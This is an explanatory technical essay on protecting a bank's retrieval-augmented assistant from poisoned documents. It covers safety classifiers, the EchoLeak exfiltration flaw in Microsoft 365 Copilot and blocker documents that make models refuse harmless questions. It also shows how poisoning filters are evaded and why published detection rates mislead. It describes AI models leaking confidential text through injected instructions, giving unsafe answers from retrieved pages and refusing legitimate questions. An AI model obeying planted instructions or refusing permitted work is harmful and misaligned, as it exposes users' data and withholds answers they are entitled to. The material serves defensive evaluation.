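An attacker who can change the rules doesn't need to defeat the solver. If somebody adds 555-0199 to the directory, the lookup approves it. If they change the liability limit to 200 in the policy document before the bank uploads it, the software may extract the false rule and reject answers that give the real limit. So the bank shouldn't automatically generate rules from the help pages those rules are meant to check.

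*LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that uses formal proofs to decide whether an agent may take an action, states that its guarantees hold only relative to the written specification and trusted inputs. For the bank, those inputs include the time of the customer's report, which should come from the call log and not from a retrieved page.

Amazon's service lets an operator save a numbered version of the rules that nobody can edit. This stops later changes to the draft from affecting live answers, but it also preserves any error in the saved version. The bank still needs someone to compare each new version with the approved policy, and it needs to control who can switch the assistant between versions.

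## How is a harmful answer stopped before it reaches the reader?

A content classifier can stop an answer that gives prohibited information, such as how to make a weapon, but it will usually let a false phone number through. It checks the answer against the operator's content policy, and "Call 555-0199 to report a lost card" doesn't break that policy, because the text itself is harmless whether the number is real or false.

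### From a policy to a score

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic turns a written policy into a classifier:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of restricted and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is on the first list and high-school chemistry on the second.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions on these subjects, with harmful and harmless answers.
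3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known tricks for evading filters.
4. The developers train another language model on the labelled examples. After each token of an answer, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful.
5. In use, the software stops the answer as soon as this score passes a threshold.

The labels in step 4 record whether a text belongs to a restricted category, not whether it is true. The bank could add "false contact details" to its policy, but the classifier would still need the correct details to detect them. It is more likely to catch advice that is commonly known to be dangerous, such as taking thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy.

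In automated tests with prompts about chemical weapons, the model with classifiers refused over 95% of attempts to evade its safeguards, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to an earlier system that used separate classifiers for the question and the answer. Some harmful answers looked innocent without the question, so the new classifier reads both together. This takes more compute. To reduce the amount needed, the developers put a linear probe in front of the classifier.

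The probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations the main model has already produced while writing. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small model. The probe checks all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to the classifier. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

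| System | Computing cost of the checks | Serious failures per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline saving is a factor of 40 relative to the second row. Relative to the first row, it is about 29, still very large. The improvement in robustness is less certain because the last row's failure rate is based on a single failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's failure rate, the testers would have expected 3.7 failures and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

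Cunningham and colleagues also compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own reconstruction of the older design refused only 0.073%. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from something other than the new architecture, perhaps a different threshold. At 0.05%, a bank that receives 1,000 questions a day would refuse one every two days. These refusal rates come from the developer and cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a classifier for a bank's policy could behave differently.

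### Guard models that anyone can run

An operator can also download a classifier. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. Llama Guard labels an answer safe or unsafe using an industry list of hazards. ShieldGemma estimates the probability that an answer violates each of four policies, and the researchers counted an answer as unsafe if any of these probabilities exceeded 0.5. WildGuard separately labels whether an answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal.

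The researchers asked five open-weight models harmful questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the share of answers that each guard flagged.

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All 20 subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

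The overall rates are similar, but ShieldGemma flagged almost nothing about fraud. Its four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, so a bank that chose it for its overall rate would have little protection against answers that help a fraudster. Agreement between pairs of guards ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every question in the test was harmful, so the rates don't measure how often the guards would block answers to ordinary customers' questions.

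### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether models that refuse harmful questions still refuse them when reading a carefully chosen corpus. They used 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models. For each question, they retrieved five paragraphs from Wikipedia, which nobody had tampered with, and told the model to use only those paragraphs. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for four of the models.

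| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

For 94.7% of the questions, all five documents were safe, and 82% of Llama 3's unsafe answers were to these questions. In one case, a model turned a page about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, the model added harmful details from its own training, despite being told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to summarising sources. Gemma's low rate of unsafe answers is misleading, because the model also refused 22% of harmless questions and seems to have been poor at using documents.

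These models are now old, and the effect is not universal. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated documents that contained the harmful answer from documents that were only on the same subject. All five of their models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the harmful answer. Same-subject documents clearly raised the rate above the no-document level only for Qwen 2.5 7B. Unrelated documents made every model safer, partly because the models replied that they lacked the information.

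A safety test without retrieval does not reliably predict how the same model will behave in a RAG system. An output classifier is useful because it can recognise harmful instructions whether they came from a retrieved document or from the model's training.

### Answers that act when displayed

An answer can do damage even if every word is acceptable. Chat software often converts markup in the text into links, images or working code. When a browser displays an image, it automatically requests the file from the image's address, and that address can contain data.

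*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from a user's emails and files. The security firm Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about company business, Copilot could retrieve the email and write an answer with an image whose address contained confidential text. The employee's software would then request the image, sending the text to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

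Microsoft already had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed external links and an allow-list of sites from which a page could load content. The link filter missed an alternative way of writing a link, and an approved Microsoft service could fetch content from other sites. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. EchoLeak was demonstrated on a live product, but Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

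A link filter is more reliable if it runs after the software has interpreted the formatting, because it then examines the links the reader would get. An allow-list is safer if it contains exact addresses instead of whole sites and excludes services that forward requests elsewhere. Content classifiers don't help much, since the visible sentence can be a correct summary of a project even when the link is harmful.

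The bank's assistant doesn't need to show external images, so the bank can disable them. The bank can also escape the answer, which means replacing characters that a browser treats as commands with codes that display as ordinary characters. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`, and an image command then appears as harmless text. Escaping everything would also disable useful links. The bank can restore those by having the model name a help page and having the bank's software insert the approved address.

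On a mobile phone, a phone number can be a link, so an answer could display the bank's real number, 555-0100, but dial 555-0199 when the customer taps it. A directory check that reads only the visible text would approve this answer. The bank's software should therefore create the link itself from the number it has checked.

### Checking an answer while the reader reads it

Chat assistants usually stream their answers, showing each word as the model generates it. A check on complete claims has to wait until the claim is finished, because later words can change its meaning. For example, "Call 555-01" could be the start of the right phone number or a wrong one, and "A replacement card is free" might continue "for premium customers".

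Anthropic's classifiers can run during streaming because they estimate from the text so far whether an answer will become harmful. Training them is difficult because a harmful and a harmless answer can start with the same words, and ordinary training would push the score for a shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight to the tokens where the probe's score for harm is highest, so the probe can score the opening as harmless until the answer turns harmful. They also average the scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. Averaging suits a long set of harmful instructions, but if the harm lies in two wrong digits, the reader may see them before the average rises.

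A system can combine checking with display in four basic ways. The table uses an invented answer of ten sentences with 20 tokens each. The model writes 50 tokens per second, and each check takes half a second, whether it covers one sentence or the full answer.

| Method | First words appear after | What the reader may see |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the full answer | 4.5 seconds | Only text that has passed every check |
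| Release each checked sentence | 0.9 seconds | Sentences that pass alone but contradict each other |
| Check each token | Almost at once | A false claim that looks normal until it is complete |
| Show everything, then retract | Almost at once | The whole false answer, for a few seconds |

Releasing sentences separately can delay the full answer. If the checks run one after another, the last sentence appears after 5.4 seconds, because each sentence takes longer to check than to write.

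Real delays can be much longer than those in the example. Holding the full answer would leave the reader with a blank screen for 17.8 seconds at the speed typical of Luo and colleagues' tests. Those were mostly programming tasks, though, and a reply about a lost card would be shorter. Amazon's solver takes 5 to 15 seconds per check, which is too slow to run on every sentence of a live chat.

Retraction is the weakest option when an answer contains a phone number, because the customer may already have dialled it. It is useless against an attack like EchoLeak, since the browser requests the image as soon as it appears. Even a token check works only if the software stops the answer promptly. During Anthropic's tests of its first classifiers, Sharma and colleagues found that an error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which is 2.6 seconds of text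 at the speed in the example.

The bank could stream general advice but hold back phone numbers, amounts and links until each is complete and has passed a rule-based check. A directory lookup is so fast that the customer wouldn't notice the pause.

### After a failed check

When an answer fails a check, what the customer should see next depends on the harm a wrong answer could do and on whether the customer can safely wait.

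| Response | Where it fits | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | No version of it would be acceptable | Instructions for fraud, or another customer's data |
| Regenerate without the suspect passage | The check has identified the passage, and others answer the question | The planted notice contradicts three help pages |
| Answer with a warning | A mistake is cheap and the reader can check | Two pages give different opening hours |
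| Abstain | A wrong answer would be worse than none | No reliable page covers a fee |
| Pass to a person | The matter is urgent or serious | A customer disputes a large payment |

Warnings are a poor choice for the lost-card number, because a customer in a hurry may ignore one and a single call to the attacker is enough to cause harm.

Regenerating an answer while the suspect passage stays in the context also gives tampered answers more chances to pass the check. Suppose a check misses 10% of tampered answers and its errors are independent. If the software keeps trying until an answer passes, up to three times, the chance that a tampered answer gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Removing the passage avoids this, but if the software removes the wrong one, it may discard the only genuine source.

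The choice between answering and abstaining can be written as a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that the answer is wrong, W the cost of a wrong answer and N the cost of giving none. Delivering the answer has an expected cost of pW, and withholding it costs N, so the bank should withhold it when:

p > N / W

If calling a fraudster is 50 times as bad as getting no number, the bank should withhold any number with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. If wrong opening hours are only twice as bad as none, the limit is 50%. It is hard to estimate the chance that an answer is wrong, partly because attacks are rare and most alarms may be false. The bank can also make withholding an answer less harmful, for instance by connecting the customer to the lost-card team.

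### Documents that cause refusals

Some attackers want the assistant to refuse to answer. A restaurant owner might want to keep bad reviews out of an AI summary, or a person with a criminal record might want the assistant not to answer questions about it. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) use the term "blocker document" for a planted text that causes a refusal. They point out that a refusal is harder to notice than a false answer, because it contains no claim to check and assistants often refuse for ordinary reasons.

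The researchers' blocker document consists of the target question and 50 tokens. To choose the tokens, a program repeatedly changes one, queries the RAG system and keeps the change if the response moves closer to a refusal. The researchers counted a question as blocked only if the system had answered it before they planted the document. With one blocker among five retrieved passages, they blocked between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the model, the question set and the kind of refusal they sought. The six models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

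The retriever returned the blockers for over 97% of their target questions and never for other questions. But each blocker required roughly 5,000 queries to the system under attack, which an operator could notice. The text was mostly gibberish. Its average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents, so a simple filter separated the two well. Blockers made for one of the small models prevented answers to at most 13% of questions on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

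Retrieving more genuine passages helped Vicuna 7B much more than Llama 2 7B. When the number of passages rose from three to ten, the attack's success rate fell from 72% to 26% with Vicuna, but only from 60% to 51% with Llama 2.

Llama 2 7B was the easiest model to block, and it also scored highest overall of three models on a trustworthiness benchmark. Shafran and colleagues suggest that a model trained to avoid unsafe answers is easier to push into refusing. Three models are too few to establish this, but later attacks use the same idea. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) presents MutedRAG, which plants a forbidden request in a document so that the model's safety training makes it refuse the user's harmless question.

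*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on newer models, with and without a filter for injected instructions. The table shows the attacks' success rates on Natural Questions.

| Planted text | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with filter | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised tokens (Shafran and colleagues) | 21.5% | 5.0% | 27.6% | 5.7% |
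| Forbidden request (MutedRAG) | 5.6% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 4.9% |
| Fluent text that supports a refusal (PoisonedRAG) | 42.8% | 28.7% | 48.8% | 30.2% |

The filter stopped most of the gibberish and forbidden requests, but most of the attacks with fluent text still worked. Li and colleagues' own attack, TabooRAG, also uses fluent text without instructions. It surrounds a harmless question with an invented risk, such as a court order against revealing the answer. Developers train their models to refuse over similar concerns, so a document that makes one model refuse often works on another. After filtering, TabooRAG's success rate across nine models and three question sets was about 1.7 times that of the best rival attacks.

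Output checks give such attackers more opportunities. The bank's directory check would block 555-0199, so an attacker who only wanted to keep customers from getting the real number could plant any false one. Defences that require several documents to agree can also keep a correct answer from customers, because a few contradictory pages may prevent agreement. If the bank responds to each attack by withholding answers at a lower level of suspicion, planted documents will cause more refusals.

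The bank can avoid much of this trade-off in the lost-card case. When a check fails, its software can ignore the model's answer and display 555-0100 from the directory. The attack then fails, whether the attacker wanted the reader to get a false number or no number. A service that summarises restaurant reviews has no directory of correct opinions to use instead, so when it abstains, an owner who planted a document to block the summary succeeds.

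## How far can published detection rates be trusted?

Most published detection rates come from testing a check on one set of planted passages, with far more tampering than would occur in a real system. The rates often don't hold for passages written differently. Even when a rate is accurate, nearly all of the check's alarms can be false in real use, because tampering is much rarer there.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

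Suppose attackers tamper with one in every 10,000 of the bank's answers, and a check has a miss rate and a false-positive rate of 5% each. Out of a million answers, 100 are tampered and 999,900 are clean. The check catches 95 of the 100, but it also flags 49,995 clean answers. Only 95 of its 50,090 alarms, about 0.2%, are correct.

If π is the share of tampered answers, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

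share of alarms that are correct = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f)

Reducing the miss rate to zero would leave the result at 0.2%. Reducing the false-positive rate helps much more.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million answers | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 48.7% |

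For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the rate of tampering. Such low rates are hard to demonstrate, because a check that flags none of n clean answers could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about 3/n (the upper 95% confidence limit). Confirming a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean answers with none flagged, but many tests in this field use about 100 questions.

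The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, because nobody knows the real rate of tampering. Experiments use much higher rates. If half the items in a test have been tampered with, 95% of the same check's alarms are correct.

At 1,000 questions a day, the bank would get about 50 false alarms daily and one correct alarm every ten or eleven days. But the tampered answers probably wouldn't be spread evenly. A planted notice could change every answer about lost cards from the day it appeared, so a sudden run of alarms on those answers would be much stronger evidence of tampering than a single alarm.

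### How RAGuard filters passages

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, present a filter called RAGuard. Two other works share the name. One is a benchmark of misleading documents, and the other is a separate defence, *RAGuard* (2026), which still awaits a test against PoisonedRAG. Cheng's filter works as follows:

1. It retrieves 15 passages instead of 5.
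2. It splits each passage into two parts and calculates the perplexity of each with GPT-2, a small older language model.
3. It flags the passage if the two parts differ unusually in this score, if either part scores unusually high, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question.
4. It removes the flagged passages and gives the model the five highest-ranked of the rest.

A text's score is the average of −log p(rᵢ | earlier words) over its words r₁, r₂ and so on, so it is high when the words are hard to predict. The filter sets its thresholds from 1,000 random texts in the corpus. It treats the highest and lowest 2.5% of differences between the two parts as unusual, but only the highest 2.5% on the other two tests. Together, the three tests could flag up to 10% of clean passages.

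Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions and wrongly flagged 2.8% of clean ones. After filtering, the system answered 99.9% of the targeted questions correctly. That is surprisingly high, because Zou and colleagues' system answered only 70% of the same questions correctly with no attack. A different model may explain part of the gap.

The proof of a lower limit on accuracy multiplies the miss rates of the three tests, which assumes that their errors are independent. But two of the tests use the same GPT-2 scores, so a fluent passage that gets past one will probably get past the other.

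The bank's planted notice has a similarity of 0.86 to the question, and the best genuine page has 0.84. To remove the notice and keep that page, a similarity filter would need a cutoff between those two scores, which could also remove a genuine page that matched the question slightly better.

### The question inside the planted passage

PoisonedRAG's released code copies the target question word for word to the start of every planted passage. In the preprint *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) investigated whether filters detect the false content or just this copied question.

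A survey of 21 published evaluations of defences found that eight verifiably used planted passages that contained the question. Another five used planted passages with a different giveaway, such as a fragment repeated up to ten times or a length that genuine passages never had. In one of these five, counting words separated planted from clean passages almost perfectly. Two evaluations had neither kind of giveaway. The published material didn't show whether the remaining six did, so eight is a minimum for evaluations whose planted passages contained the question.

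Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not include a false-positive rate at the threshold intended for practical use. The AV Filter's evaluation did include one, which ranged from 5% to 45%.

Several defences described earlier are on this list. SeCon-RAG's code includes the line from PoisonedRAG that adds the question to planted passages. All 500 planted passages in RAGOrigin's test data contained the question. Two of RAGOrigin's three scores measure how closely a document relates to the question, so its low miss rates may depend partly on the copied text. TrustRAG's paper describes removing the question, but the released code adds it.

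Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's own passages for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of them. The table gives the results for some of the filters they tested, with ten candidate passages per question.

| Filter | Planted passages missed, with the question | Missed, without it | Clean passages wrongly flagged (with / without) |
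|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% / 6.1% |
| GPT-2 perplexity threshold | 100% | 100% | 0.5% / 0.5% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% / 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% / 11.7% |
| Contradiction test from ReliabilityRAG | 93.5% | 86.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| Search for the question's text only | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5% / 2.3% |

The last row shows a reference test that checks only whether a passage contains the question and ignores what the passage claims. On the usual version of the attack, both of its error rates were lower than RAGuard's. A near-perfect result on these passages is therefore little evidence that a filter can recognise a false claim.

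RAGuard's AUROC also fell, from 0.953 to 0.758. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random planted passage a higher score than a random clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The contradiction test did badly in both versions, probably because up to five of the ten passages were planted, and planted passages that agree can form the largest consistent group.

Kumar and Sahaym measured a 19.1% miss rate for RAGuard, five times the 3.8% its developers reported. They had to rebuild the filter because they found no public code. They also set its thresholds using clean passages returned by the retriever, while the original description uses random texts. Taken literally, the original rule would flag almost every retrieved passage, since any such passage is far closer to the question than a random text. The developers don't explain in their description how they avoided this.

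The 93% retrieval rate comes from a corpus of only 24,295 documents and would be lower in a larger one. But in Zou and colleagues' test on the full Natural Questions corpus, attacks that left out the question and used only the false text were weaker but still succeeded on 69% of questions.

### Ranking well and deciding well

A detector can rank passages perfectly and still miss every planted one. Suppose it gives clean passages scores between 0.01 and 0.10, gives planted passages scores between 0.20 and 0.40, and blocks anything above 0.50. Every planted passage outranks every clean one, so the AUROC is 1, but the miss rate is 100% because no score reaches the threshold.

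On medical abstracts, a detector that Kumar and Sahaym trained caught every planted passage, but those passages were much shorter than the genuine ones. When the researchers padded the planted passages with meaningless filler to match the genuine ones in length, the detector missed 98.6% of them at its normal threshold, although its AUROC was still 0.953. With a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it would have missed 32.1%.

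The detector had learned to treat short passages as suspicious, so extra length made a passage look safe. Retraining it without the length measurement cut the miss rate in this test to 2.6%. When the researchers removed both the copied question and the difference in length, the original detector's AUROC fell to 0.503, which is so close to chance that no threshold would have helped. These changes also weakened the attack, because the retriever returned only 18% of the altered passages.

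TrustRAG's first stage makes a yes-or-no decision without producing a score, so it has no AUROC. It relies on planted passages resembling one another, which explains why deleting the question hardly affected it. But its miss rate on the medical passages rose from 0% to 82.7% after the change in length.

The released TrustRAG code, run on PoisonedRAG's released passages, removed 99.6% of them with the question and 98.0% without it. These rates don't show what remains after filtering. In a test limited to the five highest-ranked passages, all five were planted for 86 of 100 questions, and the filter returned nothing for 84. For those 84, it stopped the false answer but left the model no documents to answer from.

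Kumar and Sahaym state many limits of their work. They used four corpora, one main retriever and 40 test questions per corpus. They wrote most of the planted passages themselves from published templates. They also rebuilt seven of the defences, so an error in their version could look like a weakness in the original. One such error in an earlier draft made a rival filter block most clean documents. Their method for predicting how detection would change based on a passage's construction was wrong at 40 of 90 individual points. The comparison on PoisonedRAG's own passages is the most convincing part because it changes so little between the two versions.

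### Seven defences on one benchmark

Developers of defences each choose their own attacks, models and questions, so their results are hard to compare. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, RAG Security Bench, with 13 attacks and 7 defences. Seven attacks are designed to produce a particular false answer and six to produce a refusal, three of them only when the question contains a trigger phrase. The standard system retrieved five passages and answered with GPT-4o mini. The researchers chose 100 questions per dataset for each category of attack and ran every test five times.

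The table gives the success rates of four of the attacks on Natural Questions. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG prompt the model to weigh the passages against its own knowledge, and RobustRAG generates a separate answer from each passage and combines the answers.

| Defence | False claim (PoisonedRAG) | Planted instruction | False update (CorruptRAG) | Text that causes a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% | 88% | 87% |
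| Rephrasing the question | 62% | 93% | 83% | 97% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 94% | 89% | 88% |
| Filter for unusually large embeddings | 61% | 94% | 89% | 87% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 42% | 69% | 1% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 41% | 62% | 0% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% | 26% | 11% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 4% | 1% |

Only TrustRAG resisted all four. The two filters that examine passages one at a time had almost no effect. AstuteRAG and InstructRAG nearly eliminated this kind of refusal but gave limited protection against false answers.

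TrustRAG's protection came with a large loss of accuracy. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, the system with TrustRAG answered 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for the undefended system without an attack. In many of the benchmark's settings, the loss was over 20 percentage points. According to the logs, TrustRAG often removed every retrieved passage even when all of them were genuine.

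Other groups' figures for how often TrustRAG flags clean passages vary widely. Cheng and colleagues measured rates between 20.5% and 74.4%, depending on the dataset and attack. Using their rebuilt version, Kumar and Sahaym measured 1.4% on medical texts and 66.5% on financial ones. A bank can't predict its own rate from these numbers, because what the filter flags depends on how similar the genuine passages are to one another.

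The benchmark also includes enlarged collections, with 5 or 30 extra genuine texts for each targeted question. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with 5 extra texts and to 3% with 30. CorruptRAG's fell from 88% to 50% and 20%, respectively. Each extra text began with the target question, so the retriever ranked it highly. The bank could likewise publish several accurate pages that open with the ways customers ask about a lost card, though this helps only with questions it anticipates.

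The 62% success rate is much lower than the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported for PoisonedRAG, partly because Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the false texts, which were often unconvincing. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, the success rate against the same system rose to 84%. Zhang's team estimated that using GPT-4.1 across the whole benchmark would cost $1,440 instead of $150. An attacker needs only a few passages and can easily afford the better model, so the benchmark probably makes some defences look stronger than they are. The benchmark's PoisonedRAG passages also contain the target question.

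### Where the evidence is thin

The survey by Xu and colleagues covers 42 works on attacks that start in the corpus, but only 4 works on defences that act there. Two of those four, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, only trace planted texts after a complaint. The other two, D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers, record where documents came from. Of the remaining 52 works on defences, 33 cover defences that act during or after retrieval, and 19 cover ways to protect confidential information.

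These counts are a rough guide to the field. A language model screened thousands of abstracts, and experts then chose 132 of 552 eligible works and added three more, so a different selection could change the ratio. The survey also covers work only through April 2026.

Xu and colleagues found that few defences had been tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. They name RobustRAG and RAGShield as exceptions. Adaptive tests published in 2025 gave mixed results. Attackers who knew how the AV Filter worked sometimes got past it, while Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard withstood two adaptive attacks they had designed.

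A developer who designs both the defence and the attack has little incentive to find the best attack, so the test is more convincing when the defence fails than when it succeeds. Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own detector and got 97.7% of the planted passages past it. They therefore do not claim that it works as a defence.

What the attacker knows can make a large difference to the result. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of attacker knowledge for its three-layer filter. At the first level, the attacker doesn't know the filter exists. At the second, the attacker knows its general design. At the third, the attacker also knows which model the filter uses to compare passages. At the fourth, the attacker knows the filter's thresholds and the answer it expects.

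On Natural Questions, TRIS cut the uninformed attacker's success rate from 67% to 3% and added about 12 milliseconds per question. An attacker who knew the general design succeeded 32% of the time against the two fast layers. Adding the third layer, in which a language model compares each document with its own knowledge, lowered this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The 3% rate and the 12-millisecond delay therefore don't apply to an attacker who has read the paper. Munir and colleagues didn't test the two highest levels, which they call the most important limitation of their evaluation.

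### What a credible evaluation reports

A detection rate is useful to an operator only if the evaluation also gives the threshold and the false-positive and miss rates at that threshold. Any filter can catch more planted passages by flagging more passages overall, so a fair comparison sets the filters to the same false-positive rate. Kumar and Sahaym treat a zero miss rate as meaningless when the filter flags more than half of the clean passages.

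*GuardRAG* (2026) reports both how often attacks succeeded against its defence and how often its filter removed clean passages. In one set of attacks, the average success rate was between 0.8% and 8.0%, depending on the question set, and the filter removed at most 10% of clean passages. Those removals matter because a system reads several passages at once. At the 10% maximum, if removals were independent, a context of five clean passages would lose at least one 41% of the time.

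The evaluation should also state which model wrote the planted passages, how many the testers planted per question, and whether the passages contained the question or had an unusual length. If the testers changed the passages to evade a filter, they need to confirm that the retriever still returns them and that they still contain the false claim.

The model that answers the questions should be current. Cheng and colleagues mainly used GPT-3.5, as did Munir and colleagues. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, the most effective kind of false document differed between small and newer models, so a defence that does well with an older model may not have been tested against the attack that works best on newer ones. Cost and delay should be measured on the same configuration as the detection rate, including any slow layer that the adaptive test required.

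The bank can measure some of this itself. A month of ordinary traffic gives it about 30,000 answers, enough to estimate a very low false-positive rate if staff can confirm that the answers are clean. To estimate the miss rate, it can make a private copy of its corpus and ask someone who knows how the check works to plant false notices in it, including single notices that don't copy the question. The copy should also contain true notices of changed numbers, because even Kumar and Sahaym did not test whether a filter could tell a planted passage from a genuine correction.
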